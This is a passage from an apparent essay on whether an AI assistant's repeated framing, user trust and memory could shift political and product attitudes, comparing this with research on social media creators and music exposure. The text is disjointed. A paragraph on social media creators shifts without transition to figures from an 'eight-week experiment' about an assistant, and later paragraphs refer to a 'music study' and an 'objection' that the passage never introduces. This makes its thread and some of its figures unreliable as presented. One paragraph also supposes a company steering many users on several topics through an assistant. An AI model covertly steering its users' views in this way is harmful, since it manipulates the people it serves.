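The best evidence on trust comes from social media. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators for about five months. Some creators made mostly political videos, while others made mostly apolitical ones and occasionally brought up subjects such as climate change. Following either kind moved people's policy views about 0.1 SD to the left, compared with following entirely non-political creators. Followers rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and each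 political video from these creators probably had a much larger effect than one from a mostly political creator.

An assistant used mostly for invoices and pensions could benefit from trust in the same way. But these results come from people who could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz about the creators, and recommendations alone raised viewing only modestly. People who followed the non-political creators also became more conservative during the study, which accounts for part of the gap. In the eight-week experiment, the effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 SD among the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

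An AI's memory of its user has added little to its influence so far. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the user in three different ways, and the average gain in persuasion was 0.43 points out of 100. In the five-day study of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues found that people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions later accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions in a separate task, but no more of its impossible ones. These participants also revealed more about themselves as the days went on. The effects of a few days of memory may be a poor guide to the effects of several years, so this part of the worry is largely untested.

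A small effect on each user matters more when an assistant has more users, even though the effect on each one is no larger. If an assistant raised support for a policy by one percentage point among ten million users, 100,000 more people would support it. Velez and colleagues think effects of the size they found could matter in a close election. They also point out that outside auditors would have more chances to catch a company that steered its users on many topics at once.

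The objection therefore works against anyone who uses the music study to reassure people. It doesn't make the original argument sound, because arguments and trust involve more than mere exposure. Someone worried about the influence of arguments and trust needs evidence about persuasion, which a study of weeks of listening to trance music can't provide.

### Where the analogy holds best

The music evidence transfers best when the same recognisable thing keeps coming up, users have no firm opinion of it, and the outcome is whether they like it or are willing to try it.

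The music evidence transfers well to names and products. Suppose the assistant mentions the same accounting program nearly every time the bookkeeper asks about invoices. The name is the same each time, she has no feelings about it and no reason to argue, and choosing a program is more like choosing a playlist than like voting. Mrkva and Van Boven cite earlier research on how exposure can improve attitudes to products, brands and politicians.

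Their own work suggests that the program would have to come up more often than its rivals. Across earlier experiments, they found that Chinese characters shown nine times got an average liking of 0.77 when other characters appeared three times, but −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A recommendation is also advice, so the bookkeeper might prefer the program because she trusts the assistant's judgement.

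The music evidence also fits attitudes toward the assistant itself well, since a daily user meets the same name, tone and layout each time. Besides the rise in closeness, Akbulut and colleagues found that people became more accepting of chatbots in general over the five days. Agreement that it is acceptable to share intimate information with chatbots rose by 0.74 points, and agreement that it is acceptable to seek friendship from them rose by 0.47. As with closeness, the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

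The music evidence applies only partly to unfamiliar policy terms. After enough mentions, "covenant marriage" might stop sounding odd to the bookkeeper and start sounding respectable. But whether she would want such a law where she lives depends more on what the assistant has told her about it. The death penalty is different because she already knows the phrase and has no gap in her knowledge of the policy for the assistant to fill.

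The table compares an assistant's likely influence on public issues with what a real effect of recommended music would suggest.

| Recommended music | An assistant's frame | Likely influence of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable genre | An emphasis in changing words | Smaller |
| Sound | Claims that people can dispute | Different in kind |
| Weak prior attitudes | Often settled ones | Smaller, except on unfamiliar topics |
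| Openness to listening | Support for a policy | Smaller |
| A daily schedule | Topics the user chooses | Smaller for most issues |
| A passive stream | A partner that answers objections | Larger, if the user discusses the issue |
| No motive that matters to the listener | A source that may seem biased | Smaller once users suspect it |
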